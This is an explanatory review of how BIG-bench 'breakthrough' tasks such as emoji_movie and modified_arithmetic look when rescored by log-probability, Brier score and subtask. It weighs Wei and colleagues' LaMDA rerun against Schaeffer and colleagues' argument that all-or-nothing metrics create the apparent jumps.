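# BIG-bench breakthrough tasks rescored by log-probability and by subtask

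## The benchmark, the two tasks and the ways of scoring them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) in a text, and it generates text by picking one token after another. Developers usually build a model at several scales, or sizes, measured either in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or in the computation used for training. On most tests, scores improve steadily as models get larger. On a minority, scores stay near zero or near the level of guessing across several sizes, then climb steeply. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how much of such a jump comes from the model and how much from the scoring method. Much of their evidence comes from a collection of tests called BIG-bench.

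### BIG-bench and its models

BIG-bench is short for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, named after the "imitation game" in which Alan Turing proposed that a computer should try to pass for a human. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that 450 researchers put together 204 tasks. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, reports that the researchers came from 132 institutions and mentions ten criteria for accepting a task, including that models at the time could not yet solve it and that memorizing the internet would not be enough to solve it.

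Aarohi Srivastava and colleagues published the BIG-bench results in *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022). Average scores over many tasks rose gradually with scale. On multiple-choice tasks with three worked examples, Google's models went from nearly 33% correct with a few million parameters to around 42% with over a hundred billion. The paper uses the word "breakthrough" for individual tasks whose scores stay low as scale grows and then rise sharply. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) puts the share of such tasks at about 5%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), uses a wider term, calling an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

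The models come from a handful of families, each a series of sizes built to one design. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, gathered 56,143 results from BIG-bench's public records and listed the families behind them:

| Family | Company | Release | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 125 million to 175 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | November 2021 | 44 million to 280 billion |
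| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 8, 62 and 540 billion |
| BIG-G, dense | Google | June 2022 | 2 million to 137 billion |
| BIG-G, sparse | Google | June 2022 | 51 million to 46 billion |

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, while a sparse model uses only some. The name of Google's dense series varies between sources. Wei and colleagues plot BIG-bench results under the name LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, with the same range of sizes. DeepLearning.AI's summary describes BIG-G as a model based on LaMDA. The published accounts differ on how much text each series was trained on, so it is unclear whether the two names cover exactly the same models.

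All of these systems are now old. BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of 23 tasks on which earlier models did poorly, no longer separates good models from each other. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models exceed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard and that developers have stopped including it in their evaluations. The jumps of 2022 therefore show how one generation of models developed, on tasks that are mostly easy for models today.

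### Two tasks

In emoji_movie, the model has to name a film from a string of emoji. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BIG-bench* gives one item in full, with emoji of a boy, a pair of glasses and a lightning bolt, and the options Harry Potter, Shutter Island, Inglourious Basterds, Die Hard and Moonlight. The item's record contains a target string ("harry potter") and a list of the options, with the right one marked 1 and the others 0. An evaluator can ask for the title in free text or have the model choose from the five options, which test the same knowledge in different ways. Quanta Magazine quotes free-text replies to another item, whose answer is *Finding Nemo*. One of the simplest models produced a sentence about "a man who is a man who is a man", models of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex model answered correctly.

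The second task, modified_arithmetic, tests whether a model can pick up an unfamiliar rule from examples. According to MERA, a Russian-language test suite that reuses the task, each question shows five solved sums and leaves a sixth open. An arrow replaces the equals sign because "=" already has a fixed meaning. One real question includes the examples 102 + 435 -> 538 and 700 + 20 -> 721 and ends with "466 + 214 ->". The hidden rule is to add the two numbers and then add one, so the answer is 681 instead of the ordinary sum, 680.

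The task has six subtasks of 1,000 questions each. Three apply the hidden rule to three-digit addition, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The other three are controls in which the arrow means "equals". People find these questions trivial, and MERA's human score is 0.999.

Models began to succeed at the two tasks at different scales. Wei and colleagues list modified_arithmetic among the tasks that emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and GPT-3 first scored above the floor at 13 billion parameters. On emoji_movie the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models still failed, while the 62-billion-parameter PaLM succeeded, although it is smaller than either and used less training computation. So a parameter threshold found in one family of models does not carry over to another. Results from more recent small models support this. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*,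 tested six models on the "add, then add one" rule with numbers up to 999, writing an equals sign in place of the arrow. With eight examples, Llama-3 at 8 billion parameters and Phi-4 at 14 billion were nearly perfect.

### Exact match and the cube of p

BIG-bench names a preferred metric for each task. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which attributes many of the jumps to the choice of metric, counts 39 of these metrics. Three of them, exact match, multiple-choice grade and a text-overlap measure named ROUGE, accounted for 93% of the records that Ye and colleagues filtered.

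Exact match is 1 if the output equals the target string and 0 otherwise. A model that answers 680 to the question above gets two of the three digits right but scores 0, the same as a model that gives an unrelated answer.

This all-or-nothing rule makes the score rise late. Suppose a model gets each of the three digits right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all three right is p × p × p. The table shows a model family in which p increases in equal steps.

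| Chance p per digit | Expected digits right | Exact match, p³ | Natural logarithm of p³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.008 | −4.83 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.064 | −2.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.216 | −1.53 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.512 | −0.67 |

For a three-digit answer, raising p, the probability of getting each digit right, from 0.2 to 0.4 adds less than 0.06 to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 adds almost 0.30. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With ten digits, the score is about 0.0001 at p = 0.4 and only 0.11 at p = 0.8.

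This example treats the digits as independent, which is a simplification, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit of their own version. A model that has worked out the sum tends to get all the digits right together. Models also split numbers into tokens differently, and if "681" is a single token, there are not three probabilities to multiply.

### Log-probability and cross-entropy

The last column of the table is a log-probability score, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It is zero when that probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Cross-entropy loss is the same quantity with the sign reversed, usually averaged per token, so lower is better. In general, cross-entropy compares the model's probability distribution over all possible tokens with the true distribution. The true distribution is unknown, so evaluators put all its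 weight on the token that occurs in the answer, which leaves the negative logarithm of the model's probability for that token. In the table, the loss per digit falls from 1.61 to 0.22.

For a single item, log-probability measures very nearly the same thing as exact match. Suppose the answer is 681 and each digit is one token. The model's probability for the whole answer is the product of its probabilities for 6, for 8 after 6, for 1 after 68 and, strictly, for stopping there. This product is also the chance of getting exactly 681 if the evaluator samples the output at random from the model's own probabilities. The log-probability of the answer is the logarithm of that chance.

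The same quantity can produce a sharp curve on one axis and a smooth one on another. If five models, each larger than the one before, assign the correct answer probabilities of 0.00003, 0.0003, 0.003, 0.03 and 0.3, then on an ordinary axis the first three points are close to zero, the fourth is slightly higher and the fifth is far above the rest. On a logarithmic axis the five points form a straight line.

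In practice, two things weaken the link between the probability of a correct answer and the score. The first is that evaluators often do not sample at random. BIG-bench's records include runs at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token, as well as runs at temperature 1, where it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At temperature 0, a correct token with a probability of 0.45 contributes nothing if another token has 0.46, and the score on a single item jumps from 0 to 1 when the correct token becomes the most probable.

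Averaging also makes the two scores differ. A task's score is a mean over many items, and the mean of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the mean. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the correct answer on each of two questions, and a second model assigns 0.5 and 0.001. Under random sampling, the second model has the better expected exact match, 0.25 against 0.10. But its average log-probability is worse, −3.80 against −2.30, because the 0.001 answer pulls the average down. The task-level log-probability and exact-match curves therefore each contain information that the other lacks.

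### Multiple-choice grade, Brier score and subtasks

For questions with options, the multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The baseline is random guessing, which scores 20% on average with five options. Suppose a model shown the boy with the glasses gives Harry Potter a probability of 0.30, Shutter Island 0.31 and the other three films 0.13 each. Its grade is 0. A slightly larger model that gives Harry Potter 0.32 and Shutter Island 0.29, with the other probabilities unchanged, gets a grade of 1.

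The Brier score is the squared error between the model's probabilities for the options and the true answer, which is 1 for the right film and 0 for the rest. In this example, a small change in the probabilities improves the score slightly, from 0.637 to 0.597 summed over the five films (lower is better here too). The log-probability of the correct film also improves slightly, from −1.20 to −1.14.

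A task's average score jumps only if many of its questions flip from wrong to right at about the same model size; otherwise it climbs gradually. The log-probability of the correct option can also mislead, because it doesn't measure how that option compares with each wrong one. For example, the probability of the correct film, Harry Potter, can rise from 0.20 to 0.30 while that of a wrong one, Shutter Island, rises from 0.25 to 0.40, which leaves the model no nearer to choosing the right film.

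Subtask scoring means scoring the parts of a task separately instead of only the whole. How informative it is depends on whether the parts are steps toward the ability being tested. If the parts of a sum are its digits, 680 scores two thirds, even though a model that has missed the hidden rule and only adds will produce 680. The digit score would suggest that the model has most of the skill when it has none of it. Splitting modified_arithmetic into its six subtasks is more informative. A model with perfect ordinary arithmetic and no grasp of the rule would score 1 on the three controls and 0 on the other three, while the overall average would show only 0.5.

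### A number for sharpness

To pick out breakthrough tasks without inspecting hundreds of curves, the BIG-bench authors defined a score for sharpness. Ye and colleagues quote its purpose, to measure how far a model learns a task "only once the model grows beyond a critical scale". Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce the formula. With the models in order of size, and a "step" meaning the change in performance from one size to the next, it reads:

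breakthrough score = sign × (highest performance − lowest performance) / √(median of the squared steps)

The sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst result does, and negative if it comes from a smaller one. The median in the denominator represents the typical step, and a single very large step hardly changes it. The score is therefore high when the total change is large and the typical step is small.

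If five models score 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.30, the steps between them are 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0.28, and the squared steps are 0.0001, 0.0001, 0 and 0.0784. The median square is 0.0001, whose square root is 0.01, so the breakthrough score is 0.30 / 0.01 = 30. If the five scores instead rise evenly over the same range, at 0, 0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.30, every step is 0.075 and the breakthrough score is 0.30 / 0.075 = 4.

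The formula is undefined if most steps are exactly zero, because the denominator is then zero. Its value also does not depend on where the jump falls. Results of 0, 0.28, 0.28, 0.29 and 0.30 score 30 as well, though that family improves at the first step and then levels off. Schaeffer and colleagues treat a high value only as a hint of emergence and check it against labels that Wei assigned by hand.

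The breakthrough score also depends on whether the formula is applied to probabilities or to their logarithms. For the five models whose probability for the correct answer grew tenfold with each increase in size, the score is about 16 with probabilities and 4 with logarithms, which is the value for perfectly even steps.

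## The 2022 finding: sharp scores and gradual log-probabilities

The BIG-bench paper found that tasks drawing mainly on knowledge or memorization tended to improve gradually. Breakthrough tasks, which improved suddenly, "often involve multiple steps or components, or brittle metrics", according to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Kim's *1 Year of a Challenging Big-Bench Task*. A brittle metric is an all-or-nothing one, such as exact match.

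These are two separate explanations. A model may improve steadily without any change in its score if the metric is brittle. If the task has several parts, a model may master some of them long before it can do the whole task. Srivastava and colleagues examined both explanations by changing the metric and by scoring parts of tasks separately. Later accounts describe the change of metric in far more detail than the separate scoring of parts.

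### Seven tasks rescored

The BIG-bench paper shows seven tasks on which performance turns sharply upward at a certain model size. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists modified_arithmetic, figure-of-speech detection and the identification of chemical elements as tasks with marked breakthroughs. The BIG-bench paper also plots the seven tasks by the log-likelihood (here the same as log-probability) of the correct answer, divided by the number of characters in it, and these curves rise smoothly. Jason Wei, a co-author of the BIG-bench paper, points to this result in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. It appears in the BIG-bench paper under the heading "Breakthrough behavior is sensitive to details of task specification".

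Dividing the log-probability by the number of characters keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. "Harry potter" has twelve characters, so a model that gives it a probability of 0.001 gets −6.91 / 12, or −0.58 per character, and one that gives it 0.01 gets −0.38. For a single question, the division only rescales the curve, so the smoothness comes from taking the logarithm.

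Berti and colleagues summarize the result by saying that the leaps disappeared under smoother metrics that allow partial credit. That describes log-probability only loosely, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on 680 when the answer is 681 gets no credit for coming close.

The heading in the BIG-bench paper includes "task specification", which covers more than the metric. According to the LessWrong post *understanding emergence in large language models*, ability on emoji_movie seems to appear suddenly under exact match and much more gradually under multiple choice or log-likelihood. This is weak evidence because the post gives no reference for it. Even if it is right, multiple choice changes the task itself, whereas log-likelihood can rescore the original free-text question.

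### Scoring the parts

The most concrete example of the subtask analysis in later accounts is a chess task, checkmate_in_one. The model reads the moves of a game up to a position where one more move gives checkmate, and must supply that move. The task description, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reprints, lists the abilities involved: tracking the board, knowing the rules well enough to avoid illegal moves, and connecting moves far apart in the text. Mind Matters' *How Well Do Researchers Say Chatbots and Other AI Really Perform?* (2022), a popular account of the benchmark, reports that the models couldn't find the mating move, but that larger models were much more likely to offer a legal one.

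So one part of the task improved with scale while the score for the whole task stayed flat. Wei and colleagues' classification of BIG-bench tasks fits this pattern. They list checkmate_in_one among the tasks on which no model beat random guessing, and chess state tracking, a separate task, among those that improved smoothly.

Chess is a poor example of a breakthrough because the score for the whole task never jumped in these models. Playing legal moves is also only a small part of finding checkmate. In a hypothetical position with 30 legal moves, one of which is checkmate, a model that picks a legal move at random would score 100% on legality and about 3% on the task.

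Kim's own contribution to BIG-bench is closer to a breakthrough in which models could handle the parts of a task before the whole. The task asks whether a sentence such as "Tom Brady made a layup in the NBA Final" is plausible. A model has to know that Brady plays football and that a layup belongs to basketball, and then combine the two facts. Google's PaLM with 8 billion parameters did little better than guessing when it answered directly. Kim reports that it reached human level when the prompt led it to write out the steps first. The smaller model therefore had enough of the necessary knowledge but lacked the ability to combine the facts without writing them down.

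Mind Matters reports that most breakthrough tasks were "composite" in this sense, requiring two skills at once or several steps in a row. These accounts don't specify which breakthrough tasks the BIG-bench paper split up, how it defined the parts, or how smoothly the score for each part rose. The method is also limited in practice because, as Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) points out, for many real tasks nobody knows how to divide them into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved them.

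### Six tasks rerun on LaMDA

A better-documented test of the change of score comes from Wei and colleagues, who repeated it with BIG-bench's setup on LaMDA models, using six tasks they considered emergent for that family. In three of the tasks, the model writes out its answer. These tasks are modified_arithmetic, unscrambling the letters of a word, and transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), whose symbols stand for speech sounds. The other three are classification tasks with fixed options.

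For each task, they plotted the cross-entropy loss of the correct answer next to the ordinary score. They described two possible outcomes for the range of sizes in which the ordinary score is close to random:

- Loss does not improve either. In that case, the models really are not getting any better at the task over this range.
- Loss does improve. In that case, the models are getting better in a way that the ordinary score does not reflect.

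All six tasks showed the second outcome. Wei and colleagues put the upper end of the near-random range at about 10²² FLOPs, or 27 billion parameters. (FLOPs are floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training.) These figures are approximate, since their own list of LaMDA models has no version with 27 billion parameters. The largest five are:

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Training compute (FLOPs) |
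|---|---|---|
| 3.6 billion | 136 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| 8.6 billion | 132 billion | 6.8 × 10²¹ |
| 29 billion | 132 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| 69 billion | 292 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |

On modified_arithmetic, LaMDA's score jumps at the paper's 68-billion-parameter model, evidently the one listed here with 69 billion. That model was trained with about five times as much compute as the next smaller model and on more than twice as much text, whereas the amount of text had hardly changed between 1.1 and 29 billion parameters. The jump therefore coincides with an increase in both size and data, and there is no model in between to show how abrupt it was.

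The second outcome also leaves open what the small models were learning. Suppose the answer to a question is 681 and a model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 possible strings, for a loss of 10.8 on the whole answer. A larger model has learned from the examples that answers are three-digit numbers and spreads its probability over those 900, for a loss of 6.8. A third model spreads its probability over only the 100 that start with 6, for a loss of 4.6. In this invented case the loss falls by more than half, but exact match never exceeds 1% under random sampling, and none of the models has used the hidden rule. A falling loss is evidence that models are learning something about the answers, but that may be only their format.

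The rerun also covered only six of the 25 BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues list as emerging with GPT-3 or LaMDA. It did not include tasks where every model stayed at the level of guessing, so it is unclear whether loss would have fallen on those too. The rerun is not an independent replication, since Wei and some of his coauthors also worked on BIG-bench.

### The bend in the loss curve

On modified_arithmetic, the error rate (one minus the exact-match score) stays near 100% in the small models while the loss falls. But Wei and colleagues report an "elbow" in the loss curve where the error rate drops, on all three tasks with written answers. In his later post, Wei describes the loss on modified_arithmetic as only "slightly smoother". On IPA transliteration, he sees a large kink that is hard to predict.

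"Gradual" therefore means that the loss improves before the score does, though the loss curve may still bend. A logarithm can straighten a curve only if the probability of the right answer grows by a steady factor. Suppose that probability is 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.3 in four successive models. The logarithms are −6.9, −6.2, −5.5 and −1.2, so the last step is about six times as large as each of the others. With numbers like these, switching to log-probability reveals some early progress, but most of the improvement still comes in the last step.

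The kink in the loss on IPA transliteration is especially hard to attribute to all-or-nothing scoring, because the task's ordinary score, BLEU, already gives partial credit for overlap with a reference text. A jump in BLEU together with a kink in the loss suggests that the models themselves changed quickly between two sizes.

The elbow is harder to interpret for modified_arithmetic because half of the questions are controls, so ordinary arithmetic could account for part of it. GPT-3's results offer some support for this, since the model first managed ordinary three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters, according to Wei and colleagues, and first scored on modified_arithmetic at the same size. Separate loss curves for the controls and the hidden rule would show whether ordinary arithmetic contributes to the elbow, but Wei and colleagues treat the task as a whole.

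### Right and wrong options rise together

For the three classification tasks, Wei and colleagues also plotted the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options separately. In all three, both log-probabilities rise on average as models grow. At a certain scale the two curves separate, and accuracy rises substantially.

It seems impossible for both to rise if the probabilities of the options have to add up to 1. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models give less extreme probabilities, so the averages contain fewer very large negative numbers. An invented example with two questions and two options each shows how this works:

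| Model | Probability of the correct option on each question | Mean log-probability, correct | Mean log-probability, wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.99 and 0.01 | −2.31 | −2.31 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.60 and 0.40 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 50% |
| Large | 0.80 and 0.80 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 100% |

From the small to the medium model, the loss on the correct option falls by more than two thirds, but the medium model is no better at distinguishing right options from wrong ones. It is only less confident when it is wrong. A model that gave every option a probability of 0.5 would do slightly better than the medium model, with a log-probability of −0.69, without using any information from the questions. An early fall in loss on classification tasks may therefore reflect better-calibrated confidence, which is a real improvement but not in the ability the task is meant to test.

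The probabilities of the correct and incorrect options can also rise together if they are measured over the model's whole vocabulary instead of only the listed options. A model that learns to expect one of the listed film titles can move probability from unrelated words to all five titles. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured these probabilities in five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The probabilities of the correct and incorrect options typically rose together with training compute. But at any given probability for the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by many orders of magnitude. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question can therefore be right or wrong, depending on whether it gives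 another option a higher probability.

Small test sets make the BIG-bench curves less reliable. One of Wei and colleagues' three classification tasks, on logical arguments, has only 32 items, and they warn that this may add noise. If a model gets about half of 32 questions right, its score has a standard error of roughly 9 percentage points. Log-probability is also affected, because a single answer with a probability of one in a million lowers the average over 32 questions by 0.43. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) dropped figure-of-speech detection, one of the tasks that Berti and colleagues name as a marked breakthrough, from their rerun of BIG-bench tasks because its test set was too small and its results varied too much.

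Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, found broader evidence that the probabilities of right and wrong options move together. They tested Meta's OPT models at many points during training on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, then compared 12 tasks that improved steadily with 6 breakthrough tasks. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. On the steadily improving tasks, the perplexity of correct and incorrect options at first fell together and separated only late. On the breakthrough tasks, accuracy rose steeply once the model's perplexity on ordinary held-out text dropped below 8. At the same point, the perplexity gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen in the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves because the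 two perplexities diverge, and that models do not generally achieve this by learning to give wrong options a lower probability.

They also followed models through training. Breakthrough tasks that improved suddenly from one finished model to the next improved smoothly over the training run, although individual tasks fluctuated a good deal. The score was still accuracy, and the curve was smoother because they measured at more points, so some of the sharpness in the 2022 plots may be due to the wide gaps between model sizes.

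## 2023: the argument that the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer and colleagues turned the BIG-bench paper's observation about the metric's effect on particular tasks into a general hypothesis and tested it. They credit Srivastava and colleagues with observing that improvement can look sharp when measured by accuracy but not by cross-entropy, and with discussing whether the metric was partly responsible. They write that their own paper "converts their discussion into precise predictions". They added a formula that links model size to score, an experiment on GPT-3, an analysis of BIG-bench's published results and a demonstration that a suitable metric can produce jumps in image models.

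They also point out that tasks with several steps are not the only ones that jump, since jumps occur under multiple-choice grade, where the model only has to pick one option. But picking the right option can take several steps of reasoning, which weakens this point.

### From loss to score

The formula starts from the assumption that a model's loss per token falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N:

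loss = (N / c)^α, with α negative

Here c is the number of parameters at which the loss equals 1, and each tenfold increase in N divides the loss by the same factor. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, that probability is exp(−loss). If the answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right independently of the others, then:

exact match = exp(−loss)^L = exp(−L × loss)

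This is the p³ example with p now tied to model size. For comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues use token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. It is roughly L × (1 − exp(−loss)), and lower is better. The table uses invented values, with c at 1 billion, α at −0.5 and answers of five tokens.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance of a correct token | Exact match | Token edit distance |
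|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.0000001 | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

Measured by exact match, the ability seems to appear somewhere above 1 billion parameters, while the edit distance improves at every step. The formula also explains why longer answers "emerge" later. Exact match for an answer of L tokens reaches 37% when the loss per token falls to 1/L. With these values, that happens at 25 billion parameters for five tokens and at 100 billion for ten.

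Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute apparent jumps to having too few test questions and too few large models. The 1-billion-parameter model in the table should get 0.7% of answers right, but on a test of 100 questions it has about an even chance of scoring zero.

They admit that the independence assumption is false but defend it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. But if tokens tend to be right or wrong together, exact match stays close to the probability of getting a single token right, and longer answers hardly sharpen the curve. A jump in exact match would then mean that this probability had jumped too.

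The smooth power law is an assumption too. The evidence for such laws mostly concerns average loss over large amounts of text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* points out that the loss on a particular answer is a different quantity. The kink in LaMDA's loss on IPA transliteration suggests that this loss does not always fall as smoothly.

### Arithmetic with GPT-3

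Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two 2-digit numbers and adding two 4-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first scored the same outputs in two ways. When the answer had four or five digits, performance jumped with model size under exact match but improved smoothly under token edit distance. The difference therefore came entirely from the scoring.

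Next they generated more test questions to check whether the small models' scores were really zero. All four models did better than chance on both tasks, even under exact match. As answers got longer, exact match fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, close to what the formula predicts. The geometric fall suggests that the independence assumption, though false, is a reasonable approximation for these two tasks.

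The claim of smoothness is harder to assess with only four models. Wei and colleagues list addition with four to five digits as emerging in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the next-largest model in the experiment is 26 times smaller. The edit-distance curve has no points between the two, so it could bend there without the plot showing it. Beating chance is also easy, since a model can do it by learning how long the answers are and how they usually begin.

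### BIG-bench's own records

Other model families were closed to outsiders, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that jumps caused by the models should appear under every reasonable metric for a given task, while jumps caused by the metrics should cluster under a few. Using BIG-bench's breakthrough score, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics.

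They then repeated the count with Wei's hand-assigned labels from *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. That list includes 67 BIG-bench tasks, sorted by the model in which each ability first appeared. In these labels, jumps occur under four metrics, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact match, account for more than 92% of the cases.

That figure means little without knowing how common the two metrics are. Together with ROUGE, they account for nearly all the BIG-bench records that Ye, Fu and colleagues filtered. If most tasks use a handful of metrics, most jumps will appear under those metrics, whatever causes the jumps.

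Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps may be flukes, because BIG-bench contains so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million, but their figures (220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families) multiply to about 88,000.

A better test is to score the same task in two ways, and "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" does this with LaMDA. It takes tasks on which LaMDA's score jumps under multiple-choice grade and rescores them with the Brier score. On the four tasks it shows, the jumps disappear.

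Du and colleagues dispute this result. Suppose a test has four options per question, each correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A gets a Brier score of 1.5, summed over the options, and one that always gives each option 0.25 gets 0.75. The second score is much better even though neither model has learned anything about the questions, and only a score below 0.75 would be evidence that a model had.

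Du and colleagues infer from the plotted values that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, random guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model does better. The inference about the scaling is a guess, but the general objection is sound. Part of a smooth improvement can come from models becoming less overconfident, as happened with log-probability in the LaMDA rerun.

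Du and colleagues also trained their own models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and tracked their scores on MMLU, a large set of English exam questions, and C-Eval, a Chinese equivalent. Accuracy and the probability of the correct option both stayed at chance until the loss on the training text fell to about 2.2, then improved. The Brier score fell earlier, but was no better than chance before that point. So on these exams, using a continuous metric did not remove the threshold.

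In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models. One group of networks compressed and rebuilt small pictures. Their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the score jumped when the researchers counted only pictures whose error was below a fixed cutoff. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed similar jumps when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. These results show that a metric can turn smooth progress into a jump, but not that this happened in BIG-bench.

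### Metrics that give partial credit

If all-or-nothing scoring causes the jumps, metrics that give partial credit should remove them. Wei and colleagues had already tested this in 2022 by plotting three tasks with written answers under every metric BIG-bench provided for them, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which all reward partly right answers. The jumps remained under every metric. They left out two other tasks, including word unscrambling, because credit for matching words makes no sense there. They concluded that exact-match scoring does not fully explain the jumps.

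Schaeffer and colleagues answer that some of these metrics are themselves sharp. BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words with a reference text and takes the geometric mean of the four match rates, so a zero in any one makes the score zero. In their example, the output "hello there general" is identical to the reference but scores 0 because it contains no run of four words. ROUGE-L-Sum is based on words that occur in the same order in both texts and can combine matches from several reference answers, which favors models that make few errors. In simulations, both scores fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for instance from 0.05 to 0.1.

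If each word is right with probability p, the four match rates in BLEU are roughly p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean is p to the power 2.5. When the error rate rises from 0.05 to 0.1, that mean drops from 0.88 to 0.77, while exact match on a 20-word answer drops from 0.36 to 0.12. BLEU therefore sharpens a curve much less than exact match does on long answers. On very short answers it can be just as abrupt, because one match rate of zero makes the geometric mean zero. If the answer is a single number, it counts as one word, so BLEU and ROUGE allow no partial credit.

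The simulations show that BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum could have produced the jumps in Wei and colleagues' plots, but not that they did. Schaeffer and colleagues did not simulate BLEURT, which uses a trained language model to score how similar two texts are. Token edit distance would have been a more direct test, but neither paper reports it for the three tasks.

### Whether partial credit measures the right thing

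In his 2023 reply, Wei accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric, but argues that for many tasks users want an exactly correct answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but in his view giving it partial credit doesn't help test the ability, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Quanta Magazine used a similar sum to make the opposite case, saying that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34.

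Token edit distance gives some support to Wei's complaint. If each digit is a token and the correct answer is 378, an answer of 976 has only one more wrong digit than 376, although it is off by almost 600. If the correct answer is 400, an answer of 399 gets every digit wrong although it is off by one.

However, Wei's reply does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues' main claim that the models' underlying progress is gradual. That can be true even if users notice no improvement until the answers are right. Wei said that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict the jump, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

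His objection is stronger on modified_arithmetic than in his own example. A model that only adds, and so answers 680 instead of 681, gets two of three digits right. It will do about as well on most questions, since adding one changes more than the last digit only when the sum ends in 9. As a family of models gets better at ordinary addition, its digit score on the hidden-rule questions will climb smoothly to almost two thirds. Learning the rule, which is what the task was designed to test, then adds only the last third and looks like a minor improvement at the end of the curve.

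Ye and colleagues provide evidence that the two skills are separate inside a model. They gave Gemma-2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, sums of small numbers, with examples in the prompt that add one to each result. With 16 examples, it got 86% right under this add-one rule. They then replaced the output of six attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) with their output when the examples are ordinary sums. All of the model's answers were then correct as ordinary sums, and none were correct under the add-one rule. Replacing the output of six random heads had little effect.

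If the same happened with three-digit numbers, the altered model's digit score would still be close to two thirds, although it had lost the rule completely. The experiment covers only one finished model, so it cannot show whether the rule appears suddenly or gradually as models grow.

Log-probability gives no credit for 680, but it may mislead in the other direction, by lowering a model's score on the hidden rule as its arithmetic improves. A weak model that spreads its probability evenly over all three-digit numbers assigns 681 a probability of about 1 in 900. A better adder that is almost certain of 680 may assign 681 a lower probability than that.

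Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, makes a broader case for taking the jumps seriously on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are similar, since one wrong step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. With 20 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the chain correctly 12% of the time, and raising the accuracy per step to 99% increases that to 82%. Schaeffer and colleagues use the same formula to explain the jump, but they attribute the power L to the scoring rule, while Barak attributes it to the task, because a chain with a wrong step would not be useful under any metric.

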